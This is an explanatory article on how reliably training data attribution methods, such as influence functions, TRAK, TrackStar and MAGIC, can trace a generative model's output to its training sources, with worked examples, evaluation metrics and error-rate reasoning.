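# How reliably can the output of a generative model be traced to its training sources?

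## What it means to trace an output to a source

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video and is fitted to a large body of existing material, called the training set. Training data attribution is any method of assigning responsibility for something the model does to particular material in that set. This may be a single output, such as a paragraph or picture, or a lasting tendency, such as giving dangerous advice. Writers and artists want attribution because it might support a claim to credit or payment. Safety researchers want it so that developers can find and remove the documents that produced a harmful tendency.

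Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, break the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which training material to explain it with, and how to measure the material's influence on it. The material can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole domain, such as all the news text in the training set. A "source" can be any such unit, such as one document or image, all of one author's work, a dataset, or another model whose outputs served as training material. A provenance claim is a statement that an output or behaviour came from a named source.

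### How training ties a model to its data

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training through the example of a company that wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. The model is a formula, sales = a × advertising + b, and the numbers a and b are its parameters. Training starts from a poor guess, say a = 2 and b = 5,000. The loss measures how badly the model fits, and is the average squared gap between the formula's predictions and the company's past records. Training changes a and b to reduce the loss, and might end at a = 50 and b = 7,500. A neural network, the kind of model behind generative AI, has billions of parameters instead of two.

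A language model's training examples are documents split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is high if the actual next token had a low probability. One of the Office's examples is a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few", and of each later token given the text before it.

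In symbols, let θ stand for all the parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on one training example z. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

It gets there by way of the gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), a list with one number for each parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction, θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ), where η is a small step size. (In practice a step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples.)

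Most of the difficulty of attribution comes from the way training updates the model's parameters. Each document affects the model only by making a tiny change to parameters that every other document also changes. That change depends on how earlier documents had already altered the parameters, so nobody can work out each document's share afterwards by adding up the changes.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are trained the same way but on a different task. The developer adds random noise to captioned training pictures, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts that noise. A model that predicts noise well can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture.

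Chance affects both generation and training. The system usually picks each token at random from among the probable ones, so the same request can yield different paragraphs. Attribution methods therefore tend to explain the probability of an output, not whether it would actually have appeared. In training, a number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the documents. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will differ and may depend on different documents. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026), a study of a family of image generators related to diffusion models, found that the ranking of influential training clusters varied from seed to seed. If two rankings disagree, then, the attribution method has not necessarily failed. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which examines how advocates'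 edits to Wikipedia affect language models, repeated its influence calculation with five seeds for each of two sets of questions, because pilot work had shown that a single seed could give noisy scores that no internal check detected.

### Four claims that sound alike

Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a flood that closed a bridge, and the answer reads a good deal like an article by Dana Holt in the *Eastmere Courier*. Holt says the paragraph came from the article. That could mean that the paragraph resembles the article, or that the article was in the training set. It could also mean that the paragraph would have been different without the article, or that the paragraph has Holt's style. Small changes to the story pull these apart:

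| What happened | Output resembles the article | Article was in the training set | Output would differ without it | Output has Holt's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article and paragraph both follow a council press release. The developer collected the press release and never the *Courier*. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The developer collected the article and forty reposts of it. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
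| Only the article named the bridge's designer. The paragraph gives the name, in flat encyclopedia prose. | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer collected Holt's old blog and never the *Courier*. The paragraph is about another flood. | No | No | No | Yes |

A language model can exactly complete a passage that does not appear verbatim in its training set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and identified 50-token passages that a model would complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training set and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of these completions, and others were predictable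 patterns such as counting. When the team also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, noted that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. An exact completion of a long, unusual passage is still good evidence that something very like it was in the training set, but it is much weaker evidence that the model learned it from any particular copy.

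Whether a text was a member of the training set depends on what counts as the same text. To check whether test questions had leaked into training data, the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and those of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of eight tokens. Liu and colleagues built training sets that passed this kind of check, sharing no run of the chosen length with a target text, but a model trained on them still completed the target.

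A training document's resemblance to an output is also different from its influence on that output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared methods for finding the training documents behind a fact that an 8-billion-parameter model had produced. BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines that doesn't use the model, was better at finding documents that stated the fact than the best gradient-based method. Some documents that did affect the model's prediction never mentioned the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such documents as helping by supplying general expectations about the person or the kind of relation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that a similarity search on the model OLMo-3-7B often returned plausible-looking documents that did not necessarily make the answer more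 probable when the researchers trained the model on them for one extra step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) labels its own attribution feature "similarity not causation".

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, say that "attribution" has become an overloaded word and distinguish two meanings. They call a source corroborative if it supports what the output states, and contributive if it is training material that strongly influenced the output. A corroborative source need not be in the training set. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, add a third criterion, whether the developer used the work in any capacity. They expect the choice of criterion to matter a great deal to the people who get credit or money.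 For example, the owner of a dataset that is free to use with acknowledgement may be satisfied with a line in the model's documentation, whether or not the data affected any output.

The claim that the output would have differed has an exact form. Let f be some measured behaviour, for example the probability the model gives to the flood paragraph. Let θ̂ be the parameters after training on everything, and θ̂₋z the parameters after training again without source z. The leave-one-out effect of z is

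f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂)

Retraining a large model once for every document would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect, often with influence functions, which use gradients and need no retraining. The definition is also narrower than what people usually mean when they say something "caused" an output. In the case of the forty reposts, the effect of Holt's article is roughly zero, though removing the article and all its reposts together might change the paragraph completely. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and swapping one mixture of data for another are three different experiments, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns potential users of its own scoring method that a high score does not establish copying.

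Style is the exception because it belongs to a person, or sometimes to a newspaper or a genre, and only loosely to any document. It is also hard to separate from subject matter. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, cite earlier work in which many supposedly topic-neutral features of style turned out to vary with topic. If Holt mostly writes about floods, an attribution method may credit Holt with a paragraph about a flood just because of its topic.

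### What stylometry offers as a comparison

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, best known for identifying authors. Like training data attribution, it infers a hidden origin from finished work, but it is much older, and scholars have often been able to check its results against outside evidence. Its successes include Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's work on twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, but its failures should worry anyone with a new method. In the early 1960s, the clergyman A. Q. Morton used a computer analysis to divide the New Testament letters of Paul among six authors. A test of the same method on James Joyce's work attributed *Ulysses* to five writers and *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* to none of them.

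The analogy is limited because a novelist is one person, whereas a model blends millions of sources. But a developer can retrain a model without a given source, which is impossible with a novelist's education.

Researchers in stylometry also distinguish three tasks. In closed-set attribution, the true author is certain to be among the candidates, and the method only has to pick the best match. In open-set attribution, the true author may be absent, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer. Authorship verification asks whether two texts, or a text and a body of known work, have the same author. Miralles-González and colleagues explain that the last two are harder because they need one cut-off score that works for every text, and raw scores drift with length, topic and genre. A closed-set method only compares scores for a single text. The PAN competitions, yearly public tests in the field,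 added open-set problems in 2019 and unfamiliar authors and topics in 2021.

Most provenance claims about models involve verification or open-set questions, which are harder than closed-set ones. Asking which of three licensed archives a paragraph came from might be a closed-set question. Asking whether it came from Holt's article is verification, and asking which web page it came from, if any, is open-set. A ranking of training documents by influence always has a top entry, even when no single document mattered, so a reader who takes that entry as the source unknowingly assumes a closed set.

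### Error rates and the size of the haystack

For a test with a cut-off, the false positive rate is the share of non-sources it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of true sources it misses. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, illustrates the two rates with a trial in which firearms examiners decided whether pairs of spent cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners got all 30 same-gun pairs and all 45 different-gun pairs right. The chapter points out that the true error rate could still be above zero, because the trial was small. An examiner who wrongly matches 6% of different-gun pairs would judge 45 of them without a mistake about one time in sixteen.

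How much a positive result means depends on a third number, the base rate: how common true sources are among all the candidates examined. Suppose a training set holds a million documents, of which 10 are true sources of some output. A test catches 90% of true sources and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The results, rounded, are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sources | 9 | 1 | 10 |
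| Other documents | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

The test gives the right answer for 99% of documents, but only 9 of the about 10,009 documents it flags are true sources, or roughly one in 1,100. Any one flagged document is therefore almost certainly not a source.

The same sum is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is a flag, which has probability 0.90 for a true source and 0.01 for any other document, so the ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90. Bayes' rule then gives:

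odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before

Before the test, the odds that a given document is a true source are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,111, which agrees with the table. The ratio of 90 measures the strength of the evidence and has to be applied to the prior odds. A common mistake is to treat it as the final odds and conclude that a flagged document is 90 times more likely to be a source than not.

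The same test becomes useful when the prior odds are better. If other evidence has already narrowed the candidates to 20 documents, one of which must be the source, the odds for each document before the test are 1 to 19. If the test flags a document, its odds rise to 90 to 19, a probability of about 83%.

Combining several tests can give the same improvement, but only if the tests are independent. Three independent flags, each with a ratio of 90, would have a combined ratio of 729,000 and bring a document from the original million to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour. Tests of provenance are seldom independent, however. A word-overlap score and a similarity score will both react to the same shared phrase, so multiplying their ratios counts that phrase twice. Kaye and Stern cite a legal example of this error, *Wilson v. State* (2002), in which a Maryland court held it wrong to admit multiplied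 probabilities about two infant deaths in one family.

The other route is to use a much better test. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000 for a flagged document in the original million to have an even chance of being a true source. At the same 90% catch rate, the test could wrongly flag no more than nine in a million non-sources. Its developers would have to run it on some 330,000 known non-sources without a single false positive to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

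## How influence methods score training examples

The influence function is a formula that estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It comes from robust statistics, which studies how far one odd observation can distort a result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Most attribution methods for generative models are versions of this formula that need less computation, or attempts to repair it.

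### The derivation

The survey by Deng and colleagues derives the formula in three steps. In the average loss L(θ), each of the n training examples has weight 1/n. Pick one example z and change its weight by a small amount ε, so that training minimises

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

θ̂(ε) denotes the result, which is the original model when ε = 0. Setting ε = −1/n gives z zero weight, which is the same as deleting it.

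The next step is to find how fast θ̂(ε) moves as ε moves away from zero. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. If θ̂(ε) moved in a straight line, deleting z would shift the parameters by −1/n times this rate:

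θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The last step uses the chain rule to turn the shift in the parameters into a change in the measured behaviour f:

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and removing z from training pushes the parameters that way. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient ∇f(θ̂) gives the rate at which the behaviour changes as each parameter moves, and the transpose ᵀ makes the product a single number. Usually f is the model's loss on a query, the output under investigation. A positive result then means that deleting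 z would have made the output less probable, so z supported it.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose the training set is the four numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the model is a single number θ with loss ℓ(z; θ) = ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 6. Without the 12, the mean is 4, so the true change in θ is −2.

In the formula, the gradient of the loss on 12 is θ − 12 = −6, the curvature H is 1, and n is 4, so the estimate is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

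The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude. Deleting the 12 removes both its pull on θ and its share of the curvature, but the formula accounts only for the pull. The three remaining numbers supply a curvature of ¾, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true change, −2. For any mean, the true change is (mean − z)/(n − 1) and the estimate is (mean − z)/n, so the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, or 75% with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand.

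A second error arises when the formula converts the change in the parameter into a change in the query's loss. Let f be the loss on a query of 5. The old mean of 6 and the new mean of 4 are equally far from 5, so deleting the 12 does not change f. But the gradient of f at θ = 6 is 1, so the formula gives 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5. It extends the slope at 6 in a straight line, whereas the actual loss falls only until θ reaches 5 and then rises again. This error also shrinks with more data, because θ moves less.

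A larger dataset does not reduce the relative error of influence estimates when a fixed share of the data is deleted. For example, the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12 is 6. Influence scores estimate that deleting 6 changes the mean by 0 and deleting 12 changes it by −1.5. These scores add up, so the estimate for deleting both is −1.5. The true change is −3, because the mean of the remaining values, 2 and 4, is 3. Whenever half of the data is deleted, the estimated change in the mean is half the true change, regardless of the size of the dataset.

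### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training ends at a true minimum, where the gradient is zero, but neural networks seldom reach one. Developers often stop training early, either because the model then does better on new data or because the computing budget runs out. The gradient is then not zero, so the equation behind the derivation is false.

The Hessian H may also be singular, meaning it has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that networks with more parameters than they need have many equally good solutions. Replacing θ with a + b in the worked case has the same effect. Any pair that sums to 6 fits equally well, so the loss is flat along the line joining those pairs, which makes H singular. In a real network, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions.

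The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of H. In the a + b version, the damped estimate for deleting the 12 is −3/(2 + λ), which is almost −1.5 when λ is tiny and −1 when λ is 1. So the score depends on the choice of λ, and there are usually no true answers to tune it against. The survey by Deng and colleagues cites work in which too small a λ made the scores much less accurate.

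A second remedy replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a simplified Hessian with no negative curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it together with damping. This changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that the damped Gauss–Newton version is equivalent to a linearised form of a different experiment. The experiment starts from the trained model, converged or not, and adjusts its parameters to change the loss on one example, with a penalty for moving far from the old parameters or the old predictions. This target is called the proximal Bregman response function. A provenance claim is usually about how the model would have turned out if the developer had never collected the source. Influence scores for large models describe a small local adjustment to the existing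 model, and the two may give different results.

A separate difficulty is that training is random. A different seed gives a different model, but the derivation treats θ̂ as the only possible result. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that most attribution methods can therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how the particular model that wrote the output would have differed if its training data had been different. Researchers often average the scores over several trained models, which reduces the noise but multiplies the compute required.

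### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Gradients are also hard to store, because attribution needs one for each training example, while ordinary training needs only the average for a batch. At two bytes per number, a single gradient from an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe software that can store each layer's gradient as two thinner matrices whose product is the full gradient. They ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. However, each of their speed tests scored only 512 training passages, while pretraining sets hold many millions.

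The main methods differ in what they do about the curvature:

| Method | Needs | Main cost | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The final model, or a few saved versions | One gradient per training example | The effect of one more training step on the example |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | The final model and the training data | One pass over the data to measure curvature, two for EK-FAC, then one gradient per example | The local response of the finished model, with simplified curvature |
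| TRAK | Several trained models or saved versions | One compressed gradient per example for each model | The leave-one-out effect in a linear version of the model |
| TrackStar | The final model and the training data | One pass to measure curvature, then one compressed gradient per example | The direction of an example's influence, without its size |

Gradient similarity sets H to the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients. The score is high if a training step on z would also lower the loss on the query. The method weights all directions equally, including those in which almost any document would push the model. *Steering by Influence* argues that correcting for curvature favours influence specific to a concept over these broad changes.

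K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps some of the curvature. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) break it down into three simplifications: it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, ignores interactions between layers, and treats the signals entering a layer as independent of the gradients that come back to it. The last simplification lets two small matrices represent each layer's curvature. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one of a trillion. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how sharply the loss curves along each.

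Hong and colleagues tested these approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in score quality came from the curvature values that EK-FAC corrects. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear gain from the same correction in GPT-2-style language models, whose gradients they also compressed. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit carries over to larger models.

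TRAK compresses the gradients first. It multiplies each by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to some thousands or tens of thousands and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients is small enough to invert directly. For a classifier, the score from one model is

φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_z (1 − p_z)

where φ_q and φ_z are the compressed gradients of the model's output on the query and on z, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and p_z is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z. A fuller version of the formula divides by one more term, which in the worked case is the ¾ that turns −1.5 into −2. TRAK's developers found that this term made little difference and dropped it.

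The factor (1 − p_z) matters more for provenance because it gives a score near zero to any example that the model already predicts with confidence. The survey by Deng and colleagues cites a similar complaint about influence functions in general. The model predicts memorised text with confidence, so an influence ranking can miss a source that the model can reproduce verbatim.

TrackStar also compresses the gradients and corrects them for curvature, then rescales each one to length 1. The rescaling stops documents with unusually large gradients from topping every list. It also removes the size of the effect, so the scores can rank documents but don't show whether the top one had much effect.

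Another approach measures the influence of the query on z instead of the influence of z on the query. If f is the loss on the query, the two are equal, because H is symmetric and swapping the two gradients leaves the formula's result unchanged. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, briefly train one copy of the model to make the output more probable and another to make it less probable. They rank training texts by how much their loss differs between the two copies, which requires no gradient for any training text. In a check on only four outputs, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and retrained a small model. The loss on the output rose more than when they removed the passages that TrackStar or BM25 ranked highest.

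### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods give up the idea of a minimum and trace what happened during training. Suppose the model saw example z at step s of a run with T steps. Leaving z out of that one update changes the parameters slightly, and every later step then stretches or shrinks the change. To a first approximation, the effect on f is

η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θ_s)

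where I is the identity matrix and η_t and H_t are the step size and the Hessian at step t. (If each step averages the gradients of its batch, the result must also be divided by the batch size.) In a one-parameter problem with a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each bracket equals 0.9, so only about half a per cent of the original change survives 50 further steps. When the model saw a document can matter as much as what the document says. A cheaper relative, TracIn, leaves out the brackets and adds up gradient similarities over saved versions of the model.

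Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how far such estimates are from the truth. They left single examples out of single updates, reran the rest of the training, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The largest correctable error was a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure. Existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers nearly always use an optimiser called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The team derived a version for AdamW. These are some of the rank correlations between predicted and real effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

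| Model and data | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the optimiser corrected, nearly all of the remaining error in a small test network came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the step size and the number of training steps remaining. Rankings were almost perfect for examples used near the end of training and much worse for those used early. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. The team also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining, which a user could check to see which scores to distrust. Its rank correlation with the real error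 was 0.83 to 0.89 on small networks. But the largest model tested had about a billion parameters and was only being fine-tuned after its main training. A full pretraining run is far longer and uses most of its documents long before the end.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
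2. Train a model on each subset and record the behaviour f.
3. Predict f for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, and average it over many queries.

The test takes a lot of computation, and seed noise distorts its results. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared how much f varied between seeds with how much it varied between subsets. For a typical query to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, the variance from seeds was 3.43 times the variance from subsets. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

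The noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ now stands for this ratio and R for the number of models trained per subset. On CIFAR-10, a method that predicted the average behaviour perfectly would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For BERT, it would score about 0.98 with five. A low score can therefore come from noisy training as well as a bad method, so comparing scores across datasets is risky. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it. Their corrected test matched the accuracy of the usual five-model test with two to five times fewer training runs.

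### Near-exact unrolling

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, scores far higher than its rivals. It fixes the seed and every other source of randomness, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. It then computes the exact derivative of f with respect to all of those weights by working backwards through the training run. At each step, it tracks how a change in the model's state would alter f, and uses this to compute the contribution of each example in the batch. Summing these contributions over all steps gives each example's influence. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory. *GUILD* (2026) explains that the algorithm saves only some of them and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one.

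When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the raw predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. The comparison slightly disadvantages those two methods because they estimate an average over seeds and the test used a single seed. Still, a single seed suits provenance claims, because they concern the specific model that produced the output.

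Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retested MAGIC in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data deleted and 0.78 with 5% deleted. On a small GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, its LDS was above 0.99 at both deletion levels. The decline on CIFAR-10 has the same cause as the error in the worked case. The derivative is exact, but the prediction follows a straight line, which becomes less accurate as more data is deleted.

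Only someone with the full record of the training run, in practice the developer, can use this method. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change to the weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can fix this, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a large pretrained model, explaining one paragraph would therefore take as much compute as several pretraining runs. The method's high scores all come from small models or from fine-tuning.

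Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by measuring weighted mixtures of queries, because one backward pass can handle a mixture as easily as a single query. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their best LDS was 0.34, compared with 0.91 when each query had its own pass.

### Why a high LDS does not identify a source

LDS tests predictions about deleting hundreds or thousands of random examples at once, whereas a provenance claim is about one source. Chen and colleagues show that, if the effects of examples simply add up, the LDS is roughly the correlation between estimated and true influence across the whole training set. This correlation can be high even when the estimate for the most influential source is wrong. Suppose 10,000 examples have true influences of +1 or −1, split evenly, and one additional source has an influence of 5. A method that scores the 10,000 examples correctly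 but gives that source zero still has a correlation of about 0.999.

More accurate influence scores can give a lower LDS. Chen and colleagues designed one procedure to recover the scores themselves and another to maximise LDS. With 100 passes for 500 queries, the first had an error of 16% of the size of the true scores and an LDS of 0.34, while the second had an error of 78% and an LDS of 0.45. This can happen because queries with large influence scores dominate the error, whereas LDS counts every query equally.

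Adding up scores also hides how sources work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different relations between subsets and outcomes can produce the same individual scores. For example, one output might require at least one of two documents, while another requires both. The Shapley value, a common rule for sharing credit, averages what each document adds over every order in which the two could be added. It gives each document half the credit in both cases, even though deleting one document would have no effect on the first output and would prevent the second.

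Random deletion seldom tests this kind of redundancy. In the invented case of Holt's article and its forty reposts, a random half of the training set would leave out all 41 copies about once in two trillion draws. Every model in the test would have seen the text, so the LDS could not measure what happens without it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, rejects the LDS for a related reason. When many attributes each appear in more than half of a set of face photographs, plenty of examples of each remain after half the set is removed. The effect on the output can rise sharply once enough of them are missing, and no sum of individual scores can predict that rise.

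Leave-one-out correlation, which *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists separately from LDS, tests single sources directly. Researchers delete one example at a time, retrain, and compare the real effects with the predicted ones. Both tests take too much computation for routine use. Deleting one example also usually changes the output far less than deleting hundreds. On CIFAR-10, seed noise already exceeds the effect of deleting whole subsets, so it would hide the effect of deleting one example unless the researchers fixed the seed or averaged over a very large number of runs.

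## How often influence scores find the right training text

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about retraining, but someone making a provenance claim usually wants a short list of training documents and some idea of how many of them are actual sources. Measuring that number requires a model whose sources are already known, which is not the case for ordinary models.

### A test with known answers

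In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published an experiment that gets round this by removing data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and a second on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since those answers depended on the removed sentences.
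4. Rank training sentences by their influence on each answer, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The models used the old, small GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC each ranked a sample of about five million sentences.

A grammatical question is a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, and the model passes if it gives the correct one the higher probability. For the ranking, the team took each training sentence's influence on the correct version and subtracted its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two versions share. Facts work the same way, with a wrong answer in place of wrong grammar. The table gives the best influence method's precision, meaning the share of its top ten that had the property, for the models with the most training data:

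| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Best precision in the top ten | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
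| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Worse |

The 86% is based on fewer than 90 of the 1,000 "there" pairs, because the model got 91% of them right even without the removed sentences, against 98% with them. Subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence also matters. For reflexives and words like "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training data. In a real dispute there is usually only the output, with no incorrect version to use for the subtraction.

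Many of the misses were still loosely relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

Facts were among the hardest cases, and the Wikipedia facts had the lowest precision in the table. Even 26% is far better than chance, because sentences that name both of a fact's entities are rare among five million others. But when K-FAC ranked the Wikipedia sentences, 66% of the top ten named only one entity, for example Paris without France, and only 19% named both. One reason is that single mentions are much more common. Another is that they can have a real effect, because a model trained on many mentions of Paris is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. A third reason is an artefact of the method. The team rescaled every gradient to length 1, which gives a name more weight when the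 sentence contains little else. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Some of these misses may have been real sources. The count accepted only sentences that named both entities, but for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the team had also removed sentences that named just one. Removing either kind could have caused the second model's failure to learn a fact. The 26% and 35% are therefore the share of top-ranked sentences that a reader might accept as evidence for the fact. The share that affected the answer could be higher.

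It is unclear how far the figures apply to current models. The largest model tested had a few hundred million parameters, and the team used a single random seed, although influence rankings can change from seed to seed. Only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in Wikipedia passed the third step. The team also chose grammatical patterns that plausibly depend on particular sentences, and influence scores may do worse on abilities that a model learns from its training data as a whole.

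### Why keyword search is hard to beat

BM25 only matches words, giving rare ones more weight, yet it found the right sentences for reflexives every time. The two versions of a reflexive question differ only in a word like "himself", so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for that word. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the match on "Paris", so a sentence about cheese from France scores as well as one about the capital of France. BM25 did much better on facts when the team ranked by the correct statement alone.

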